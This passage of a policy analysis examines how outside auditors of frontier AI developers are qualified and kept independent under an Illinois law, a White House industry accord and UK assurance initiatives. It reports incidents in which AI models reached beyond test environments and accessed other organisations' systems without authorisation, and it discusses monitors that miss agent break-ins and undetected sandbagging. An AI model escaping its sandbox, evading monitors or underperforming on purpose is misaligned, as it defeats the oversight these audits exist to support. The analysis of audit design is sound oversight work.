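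The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". This includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The clause sets no minimum number of experts, length of contract or level of expertise.

The clause is also oddly worded, because it requires the firm to have experience hiring experts but doesn't expressly require any of them to work on the audit. A firm that hired two safety researchers for a project in 2027 could send a team of generalists to the developer in 2028 and argue that it met the requirement. The attorney general could reply that the firm must be competent to perform this particular audit, and that a team of generalists lacks that competence.

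Nobody approves the auditor beforehand. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that the law creates no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board. The state will publish a list of registered developers, but not one of auditors. So the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent, as it is under the EU Code, and the attorney general can challenge that judgment only afterwards. The Act's penalties also fall on the developer and not the auditor, though an auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps a claim under another law.

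### Financial interests and fees

A developer may not retain an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". This clearly disqualifies an auditing firm that owns shares in the developer or one in which the developer has invested.

It is much less clear whether selling the developer other services creates a financial interest. Read narrowly, the phrase covers only ownership or something close to it, such as a loan, but read broadly, it clearly covers a large consulting contract. The next sentence of the Act lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services", and lawyers could cite it in support of either reading. It might show that ordinary fees were never a financial interest, or it might be an exception for the audit fee, which would be needed only if fees otherwise counted.

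The answer affects how many auditors there are. Malackowski and Malackowski take a very broad view. They argue that many specialised evaluation laboratories have research relationships with the developers they would audit, and that the law forbids this. The wording doesn't go that far, because a research relationship need not involve money. But if a court did read it that way, Illinois would lose many of the people who know frontier models best. The narrow reading keeps them eligible, along with every consultancy that already works for a developer. (The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, which could gain if the laboratories were excluded.)

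The ban also mentions only the auditor and the developer. Unlike the EU Code's definition of independence, it doesn't mention the developer's subsidiaries or associates, so it is unclear whether an auditor could hold shares in a developer's parent company. It also doesn't clearly cover shares that the auditor's employees own.

The clause on pay is stricter and bars the developer from making "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on the audit's results. "Any payment" is broad enough to cover a promise to renew a consulting contract in return for a clean report. The clause doesn't cover an auditor's unspoken hope of being rehired the next year, and the Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can use the same firm.

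The Act lacks two familiar safeguards. Section 10(d) does not expressly bar a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write, and the Act requires no cooling-off period. To challenge such an audit, the attorney general would have to argue that it was not "independent", a word the Act uses but does not define.

### What the auditor sees and what everyone else sees

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. These limits are understandable when the documents describe how a model could help with a weapon, but they also make it harder for the auditor to defend a finding a year later or show another auditor how it reached that finding.

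The Act gives the auditor no procedure for appealing to the state if the developer withholds information, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. The auditor can note the omission in its report, which must describe the information it reviewed.

The report must also cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
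- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority;
- the audit's methodology and the names of the people who worked on it;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its personnel have.

The second amendment added the last two items but weakened the requirement to report findings. The 11 May version would have required the report to include "any identified instances of noncompliance". Under the final text, the report might omit a skipped review if the auditor decides it wasn't material.

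Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The 11 May version would have let state officials request a copy with redactions only where federal law required them. Under the final text, officials get a copy in which the developer may make the same redactions as in the public one, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to investigate using only what the developer publishes on its website. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, which at least preserves it for any lawsuit.

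The Act requires officials to review reports of safety incidents, but it doesn't specifically require them to review audits. The emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in a yearly report. The first report is due by 1 January 2029, perhaps before some developers have published an audit.

### A security firm audits its client

A hypothetical firm certifies companies' cybersecurity. It has audited hundreds of businesses but has never tested an AI model. Last year it hired one freelance researcher in frontier AI safety for six weeks. A developer pays the firm $2 million a year for advice on protecting its model weights, and now offers it a fixed fee of $600,000 for the Illinois audit.

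The firm would probably satisfy the clause on auditing standards. It knows how to sample records, interview staff and document evidence, and there is no detailed standard for frontier AI to break. If the clause means the accounting profession's rules, the firm might need to bring in accountants.

To show competence, the firm can point to its long experience of auditing and its contract with one relevant expert. The Act refers to "individuals" with technical expertise, so the attorney general could object that one researcher isn't enough. The firm could answer that objection cheaply by hiring a second researcher for a short project.

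Neither company owns any part of the other, so whether the firm has a forbidden financial interest depends on the consulting contract, which is worth more than three times the audit fee. The developer's lawyers would argue for the narrow reading, and they would have a reasonable case because legislators could easily have banned consulting by name.

The firm has no trouble complying with the clause on pay, because its fee is fixed and nobody has mentioned the consulting contract in connection with the audit. But everyone at the firm knows the developer could cancel that contract next year.

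The best objection is that the firm would be judging its own work. The developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased model weights, and the firm advised it on that. This part of the audit is hard to call independent in the ordinary sense. But section 10(d) lists some forbidden ties, and self-review is not among them, so a court might decide that the list is complete.

Curran's neighbour would now fail the competence test, while this firm has a good chance of passing every clause. Readers of its report might not learn about the consulting, because the Act requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest of the "personnel involved in the audit", and the consulting contract belongs to the firm. A careful auditor would disclose the contract anyway, but a less careful one could describe its procedures for managing conflicts and state that no member of the team had any,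 without mentioning the contract.

### An audit of promises

The Act requires an audit of compliance with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk. The audit does not cover the separate sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, and the auditor does not have to test any models. Some law firms' descriptions of the Act could therefore mislead a customer. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require audits "of AI models", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models".

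This makes auditors easier to find. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because traditional auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But it suggests that firms in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditors and firms that do SOC 2 audits (a common type of audit of how companies protect customers' data), could build the missing expertise by 2028. That seems realistic, because a firm that already knows how to check whether a company follows its own procedures needs some people who understand frontier AI, but not the scarce biologists and elicitation experts that the EU Code's evaluations need.

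A clean audit shows only that the developer complied with a framework it wrote itself. NYU Stern's center considers the requirement modest for this reason. It also notes that several laboratories' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer satisfies whether or not it consults anyone.

The penalties could make this worse, because a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. If it promises that two outside teams will each test every flagship model for four weeks, it is in breach as soon as one team gets only three. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising only to "consider appropriate external testing", which the developer would probably never breach.

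The Act limits this a little. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a specific promise is replaced with a vague one. But the Act requires only a description of the approach and sets no minimum standard for it.

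Cooley expects more from these audits, including verification that safeguards work. The Act doesn't list that among the report's required contents, so NYU Stern's reading is closer to the text. Some audits may still go further, depending on how much the developer promised in its framework. If a developer promises that a safeguard will block a stated share of harmful requests, the auditor can hardly confirm compliance without examining the tests behind that number, and might want to repeat them.

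Even a narrow audit can reveal facts that people outside the company would not otherwise learn. An auditor might discover that a company completed its risk assessment a week after releasing the model, or that the executive in charge of safety had no power to delay a release. In California and New York, the public mostly has to take the company's word on such matters.

### Whether publication can make up for loose rules

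Defenders of the Act can argue that publication will partly substitute for an approval system. Akerman compares the law to federal securities regulation, in which the government requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Critics will be able to read how the auditor worked, look up the people on the team and see who signed. If the security firm in the example sent no one with a background in AI safety, a researcher or journalist could quickly find out. A lead auditor who wants more of this work therefore has a reason not to sign a report that would damage their reputation.

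This improves on the EU Code, under which the public may never see how a developer chose its evaluator. Outsiders can check the auditor's qualifications from a list of names, but the findings are harder to check because critics can't see the evidence. The developer also controls the redactions and can claim that details of the method are trade secrets, although it generally has to describe and justify what it removes.

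NYU Stern also rejects the trade groups' complaint that the law came too early. Developers and auditors have almost 18 months between the signing and the first audit duty, and the center expects the requirement to create expertise and methods. Malackowski and Malackowski draw a similar lesson from the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which in their account built a profession around auditing, with independence rules and documented methods. In that case, though, Congress decided "who was qualified to look", and Illinois left that decision out of its law. Demand from developers will probably produce firms that sell these audits by 2028. It is less certain that the firms will be good, because developers choose their own auditors and the Act gives auditors no added reward for being thorough.

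### A federal scheme could take over

Section 17 of the Act allows developers to follow federal rules instead. The emergency management agency must identify federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose standards for reporting serious incidents are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter. The federal rules must also aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent third-party audits with equivalent or stricter requirements.

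A developer then declares that it will follow the federal scheme, and Illinois treats it as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also breaks Illinois law, so the state can enforce a federal standard even if the federal government doesn't.

Under the 11 May version, federal rules could have substituted only for the section on incident reporting, so the state's audit requirement would have stayed in force. The 19 May amendment allowed them to substitute for the whole Act and added the condition about audits. Under that condition, federal auditors would have to examine the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. This differs slightly from the Illinois audit, which doesn't cover the section on incident reporting.

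Much depends on what the agency accepts as "substantially equivalent". Illinois's tests of competence and independence are so loose that an undemanding federal scheme could match them. The federal government has so far tried harder to discourage state AI laws than to replace them. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that Illinois and other states were pressing ahead six months after the president warned them not to regulate AI. In July, Latham & Watkins thought that a future federal framework with audits could qualify. The White House accord of September calls for auditors, but it is voluntary, and only a federal document that "requires" an audit can qualify under section 17.

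## The White House accord: outside auditors by the end of 2026

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence".) The companies promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois developers will need one in January 2028, but the accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump published it as two pages, one of them for signatures.

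Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth signatory was Elon Musk, for a company that Mascellino lists as xAI and the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Mistral AI, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

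1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
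4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, an outside auditor examines a company's safeguards and monitoring. This could involve testing a model for a particular danger, as an EU evaluator does, or comparing the company's conduct with its published framework, as an Illinois auditor does.

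The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents all happened during testing, so an auditor who examined only the products that customers use would miss where the controls had failed.

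### The dates agreed in December

The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The table is based on Stan's summary of the White House statement.

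| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

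The statement describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the companies' promise to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous, whereas an auditor could assess a set of controls just once. The companies also promised only an "external" auditor, while the accord calls for an independent one. A consultancy that earns millions of dollars a year from a developer is external but hardly independent. The independence requirement should still apply, because the meeting was held to implement the accord, but a company that wanted an easy audit could cite the looser wording in the statement.

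The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have little to audit against. The company might ask the auditor to help write the missing standards. If the auditor agreed, it would later be assessing its own work, which is the conflict Desai warns about.

The board committees are also likely to meet too early to learn much from the auditors. A committee that meets on 31 January will review the work of an auditor hired perhaps a month before. Brundage and colleagues expect even a light assessment to take weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance before the auditor has reported anything.

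The accord's board committee receives the auditor's reports, but Mascellino doesn't describe it as having the power to choose the auditor. A company's management could therefore make that choice, possibly before the committee has met. US law makes a listed company's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, responsible for hiring the firm that audits its accounts, so executives don't pick the people who check their figures.

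The companies have 19 working days between the meeting and the hiring deadline, not counting Christmas Day. That is less than the 20-day public call that the EU's Code gives as an example of a search for evaluators, although the signatories have known since September that they would need an auditor. All six are now looking in the same small field with the same deadline, so a company that wants one of the few specialist evaluators may find that a competitor has already booked it. A general audit firm will be easier to find and could satisfy the accord just as well.

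### What the companies have not promised

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline to finish, so one company could receive its report in March 2027 and another in 2029, and both would have kept their promise.

The audit's scope is nearly as open. The auditor assesses whichever controls the company has chosen to have. If the company has no way to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests, for example, the auditor has no such control to assess. A good auditor would report the gap if its contract allowed it to look for missing controls as well as check existing ones. The minimum standards due in January may help, but they are internal standards, which suggests that each company can write its own.

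The public may learn very little about the audits, because Mascellino describes reports going to the board committee but mentions no promise to publish them. The companies agreed to announce their plans for technical controls, but they promised only to hire an auditor, so a signatory could meet the deadline without naming the firm. The Reuters report on the December meeting doesn't name an auditor hired by any of the six companies. Illinois will at least require a redacted report that names the people who did the work.

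The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A committee of each company's own directors formally reviews compliance. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. The White House could embarrass a company that hired no auditor, and that company would stand out if the other five had kept their promise. The Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking promises in their privacy policies and might try the same approach here, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise this vague.

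### Two ways to keep the same promise

Two hypothetical signatories illustrate how much audit engagements could differ. Both use software that monitors their AI agents and raises an alert when an agent tries to enter a system without permission. Staff must review every alert within a day.

The first company hires a cybersecurity audit firm and shows it the 400 alerts from the past three months. The auditors pick 40 at random and find that staff reviewed 39 of them on time. They interview the manager in charge and read the written procedure, but they never use a model. Five weeks after starting, they tell the board that the control is working, with one minor exception.

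The second company hires a specialist evaluator and gives it access to an unreleased model in a copy of the environment where the company's own agents work. The evaluators spend three months getting the model to break into target systems they have set up, while trying not to set off the software. The model breaks in 100 times, and the software raises an alert for 55 of the break-ins.

The first company's auditors could not have found failures like those 45, because they sampled only from alerts, and a break-in that the software misses doesn't produce one. Their result of 39 out of 40 measures how quickly staff respond to alerts, not how often the software detects break-ins. Yet both companies can truthfully announce that an external auditor assessed whether their controls were working, and the first company's result looks better.

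The cheap review is still useful because it could reveal that staff at the second company ignored half their alerts, which an evaluator who studied only the software might miss. Desai argues that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. But the accord calls for an auditor *or* an evaluator, so a company can hire just one and leave part of the control unexamined.

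By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, neither engagement would cost enough to matter much to companies of this size. A signatory that chose the narrow review would more likely do so because it is quicker, exposes fewer secrets and is less likely to produce unfavorable findings.

### The audit firms' objections

Two audit firms, Schellman and A-LIGN, criticised the accord within six weeks of the signing. Schellman's Desai objected in *Fortune* that it doesn't define qualification or independence, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Three days later, Federal News Network published the A-LIGN commentary under a headline about the need for rules for "people like me".

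Both firms are right that the accord leaves "qualified" undefined, but their own definition deserves some scepticism because they sell audits to technology companies and so have a commercial interest in the rules. If the word came to mean accredited, Schellman would benefit because it already sells accredited AI assessments, and a small research laboratory that had spent years testing frontier models might be shut out. The laboratory would have the advantage if the word meant experience of testing those models.

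Desai's proposals are fairly moderate. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before starting work, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. They would need minimum qualifications and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Their reports would state what they did and did not examine. Desai also wants the standards to be practical for smaller developers, because assessments that only the largest companies can afford would leave part of the market unassessed.

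The signatories could adopt some of these measures before the end of December. A contract can require the auditor to disclose its other business with the company and to list the risks it did not examine. Minimum qualifications and quality review will take longer, because somebody first has to set the qualifications and choose the reviewers.

For Desai, the real test comes when an evaluator finds something the developer would rather not hear. If the evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity weakness in a model, the developer might dispute it or try to narrow the scope of the work. The accord relies on the internal team to fix problems and on the board committee to supervise the response. If the evaluator gives in and describes the weakness as minor, the committee will be misled and will probably approve an inadequate fix. Mascellino's account mentions nobody outside the company to whom the evaluator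 could take the dispute.

### The case for starting quickly

On the day of the signing, the vice president defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump used the term "self-police" to describe the arrangement, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu (2026) summarized the terms more bluntly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

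Zuckerberg said at the White House that the signatories wanted the public and their customers to have confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, rather than the only thing the companies would ever do. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the leaders in the room disagreed about how serious the risks are, which may help explain why the accord is so vague. The six competitors could agree fairly easily that outsiders should check their controls, but they would have had much more to argue about if the accord had limited an auditor's other business with them.

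Some supporters of self-regulation also want more detail. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways. But Londono thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

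The best argument for the accord is that it creates paying customers for auditors now. Auditors who work for the signatories in 2027 will learn how these companies operate and which methods work for finding problems, a year before Illinois requires anyone to hire them. A firm could later cite that work as evidence of the competence Illinois requires. Even in an imperfect early audit, auditors could also find a serious weakness that would otherwise remain until 2028.

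But shallow audits would count as experience too. If the largest developers all buy narrow reviews in 2027, they could argue in 2028 that narrow reviews are the "generally accepted" standard that Illinois requires. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They know the technology better than almost anyone, but if those standards cover audits, the companies will have helped decide how demanding their own audits should be.

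### From a promise to a federal requirement

The accord acknowledges that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding, although Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

If Congress copied the four layers into a statute, developers would have to hire auditors, but the law would not specify who could do the work. It would be looser than the Illinois Act, which forbids financial interests and requires some evidence of competence. It probably wouldn't replace the Illinois audits, because a federal substitute must also cover incident reporting, and in Mascellino's account, none of the four layers requires a company to report incidents to the government.

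Another possibility is a new regulator for frontier AI. In July, before the accord, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms' fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

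A body like this could fill most of the gaps in the accord. It could keep a list of approved auditors, limit their other business with developers and remove those who sign careless reports. It could probably also update its rules faster than Congress could amend a law. But developers would pay for it, so it would need a supervisor that understood frontier AI and was willing to overrule the industry. It would also need legal backing. Federal law in effect obliges brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but a developer that joined an AI regulator voluntarily could leave when it disliked the rules on auditors.

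## The United Kingdom: building an assurance market before a mandate

The UK has no general law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside evaluation. It has tried to build a supply of assessors first, without guaranteeing them customers.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended that position on 6 December 2026, telling the BBC that a British law on frontier AI might lose the country its access to the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported that Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argued that the risks would not go away just because Britain passed a law. Ministers want to agree common safeguards with other countries first, during Britain's presidency of the G20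 in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The government has not ruled out legislation, though. In October it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same amendment more narrowly, as a way to learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Even if Smith is right, giving officials the power to test a model wouldn't require its developer to hire an outside evaluator.

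### What the roadmap found missing

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out a plan for increasing the supply of AI assurance. The government uses the term to mean measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. This covers far more than frontier AI. Providers include firms that check a bank's lending software for racial bias and companies that sell tools for such checks.

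DSIT found that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggled to find and keep people who understood machine learning as well as law and AI governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. It also found that people who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. These two roles resemble those of a compliance auditor and an evaluator of frontier models.

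Assessors also struggle to get information. Clients worry about revealing trade secrets, and many don't know what an assessor needs, so they may share too little or too much. DSIT's remedy was to map the information that each kind of assessment requires and turn the results into guidelines. These could help a cooperative software supplier that has never been assessed, but they won't do much when a frontier developer knows what an evaluator wants and doesn't want to share it.

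Buyers had little to help them judge quality. Technical standards for AI were unfinished, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. In *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, most assurance firms stressed the need for accepted standards and for accreditation against them.

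The last obstacle was innovation. Assessment methods have to keep up with AI, but outside firms rarely see how developers build their systems, and DSIT judged that market incentives to invest in new methods were weak.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

DSIT considered three ways to help customers recognise a good assessor: professional certification or registration for individuals, a quality mark for assessment methods, and accreditation for firms.

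A quality mark would make one firm's bias audit easier to compare with another's. But DSIT worried about cost and delay because of experience with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. A mark could also suggest that experts agreed on a method when they didn't, and make it harder for a firm to switch to a better one. This objection is especially strong for frontier models, because a new model can make last year's test useless.

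UKAS was already piloting accreditation for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. But DSIT thought that assurance services were too varied for one general set of requirements, and that there were too few standards to judge firms against.

DSIT started with individual assessors because it expected a recognised profession to do the most for quality and growth in the near term. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people in cybersecurity. But it thought creating a regulated body immediately might be premature, so a consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assessors need. Certification might follow, perhaps beginning with AI auditors, since auditing is relatively mature.

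This is a sensible order for a young and varied market, but it deals with qualification before independence. A certificate can show that an auditor knows how to review a risk assessment, but not whether the auditor's employer earns half its income from the company under review. The code of ethics could include a duty to disclose that, but signing it will be voluntary. The government postponed accreditation, which is the most direct check on a firm's impartiality of the three options.

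The government also committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assessing highly capable AI. Its previous competition, for methods of auditing bias, awarded a little over £500,000. But a thorough assessment of a frontier developer may cost $1 million or more, so £11 million would pay for only a dozen or so.

### Progress since September 2025

BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which started work on 8 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are UKAS, the national standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. They know a great deal about standards and professional qualifications, but none is a specialist evaluator of frontier models.

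The consortium has an initial term of one year to produce the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs. If it meets that deadline, all three will be ready around June 2027. That is too late for the companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of 2026, but about six months before the Illinois audit duty begins. Any professional certificate would come later. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, also expects certification to start with auditing.

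It is less clear what has happened to the £11 million. The first round was due to open in spring 2026, but OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated on 28 July, still describes the grants in the future tense and names no recipients. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the OECD may have reused the government's original wording. According to the entry, the fund focuses on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, so some of the money may go to assessing AI in sectors such as manufacturing and financial services.

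A larger sum is going to the companies that might buy assurance. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* announced £100 million to expand BridgeAI, which helps British businesses adopt AI, and listed assurance among the support it offers. Any new customers for assurance will mostly be businesses that use AI, which have no reason to commission tests of an unreleased frontier model.

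Ministers have since taken an interest in verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office deferred the details of that support to the coming months.

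### What the market figures count

The official market figures come from DSIT's November 2024 report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. DSIT commissioned a consultancy to estimate the size of the market, according to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. OECD's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2025) lists the DSIT report's other evidence as a large industry survey, expert interviews and focus groups with the public. The table combines the figures in Burges Salmon's *AI assurance the UK market and government actions DSIT report* and BCS's *What is AI assurance*.

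| DSIT's estimate for the UK, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Firms that supply AI assurance goods or services | 524 |
| Specialised AI assurance firms among them | 84 (a 2023 study found 17) |
| Employees | 12,572 |
| Gross value added | £1.01 billion |
| Share of that from specialised firms | about £360 million |

Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it, so their revenue would be higher. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 UK-based firms, which suggests that many of the 524 are foreign companies selling in Britain.

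These figures don't show how many firms can test a frontier model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names two firms, Apollo Research and Faculty, as examples of the British ecosystem that grew up around the government's AI Security Institute. It doesn't attempt a full count, so there may be more. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but they work for the government and don't add to the supply of commercial evaluators.

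Suppose five of the 524 firms could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each had 30 people on that work. Those 150 people would be about 1% of the staff in the official count, so the national figures would hardly change if all five firms closed. If banks and hospitals doubled their spending on bias audits, the market would look much healthier, even with no more biologists available to test frontier models.

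The wider market could supply more of the auditors that Illinois needs, because firms that review how banks govern their AI already have many of the skills the work requires.

Forecasts for the whole market are also uncertain. The government thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, almost 19 times its 2024 size, if barriers to adopting AI come down. The BCS announcement repeats this forecast, but in it a techUK director mentions potential sixfold growth over the next decade.

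### Whether supply or a mandate should come first

The case for building the supply of evaluators first is that a law can't create experienced ones by its start date. If Parliament had required outside evaluations in 2025, developers would have competed for the same few teams, and the law might have needed an exception like the one in the EU Code. Under Britain's approach, a later law could also cite work such as the consortium's skills framework, which would be more definite than the "generally accepted" standards in the Illinois Act.

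techUK argues that the customers already exist. It says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money in and that insurers consider it when they decide on cover. In techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), the association adds that practitioners exist too, but lack established training routes and recognised accreditation. If that is right, a professional qualification might be enough to get the market going without a mandate.

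It is probably right for much of the market, but frontier evaluation has different customers. A hospital may pay someone to check its diagnostic software, but it is very unlikely to pay for three months of tests on whether the underlying model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. It also couldn't give the evaluator the necessary access. The developer can, but it may not want to pay for tests that could produce unfavourable results.

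This makes investment risky. A firm that wanted to test for biological risk would have to hire scarce specialists and build secure facilities to serve a handful of developers that could take the work in-house the next year. A legal duty to buy an outside evaluation would give the firm a reason to expect customers, and interface made a similar argument for outside assessment in the EU. *Assuring growth* (2024), by the British think tank SMF, found that most assurance technologies needed investment in research and development before they could operate at scale. It also listed uncertainty about regulation and demand among the reasons the global market was still open. That finding doesn't by itself justify a mandate, since a government could also end the uncertainty about regulation by promising never to introduce one, but few investors would fund new evaluation capacity in response to such a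 promise.

Members of Parliament have started to press for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, believes Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country, according to Constantin.

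Reynolds's fear of losing access is reasonable, because the leading developers are mostly American and could probably afford to delay a British release. But access isn't secure without a law either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September the White House asked developers to keep new models from the AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute waited 17 days to get its access back. A British statute might not have prevented this. The EU's experience is more encouraging, since several leading American developers signed its Code, though the EU is a much bigger market and so harder to leave.

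Foreign mandates could also support British firms. Neither the EU Code's criteria for evaluators nor the Illinois tests for auditors reserve the work for local companies, so a British evaluator could build its business on the demand created by other governments' rules. Britain would then gain some evaluators without a political fight over its own mandate, but it would have no say over what they examined.

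Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the government buy assurance services itself. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would approve the firms that met them, and public bodies could then hire those firms. New firms could keep their costs down by using Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. The institute would need a wider remit, but developers would face no new duty, so the plan avoids most of Reynolds's objection. It would probably produce more firms that can test a model in a power station's control system than firms that can test one before release, because a public buyer can only give an evaluator the access that the buyer itself has bought.

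## Who can evaluate frontier models today, and how much work they can take

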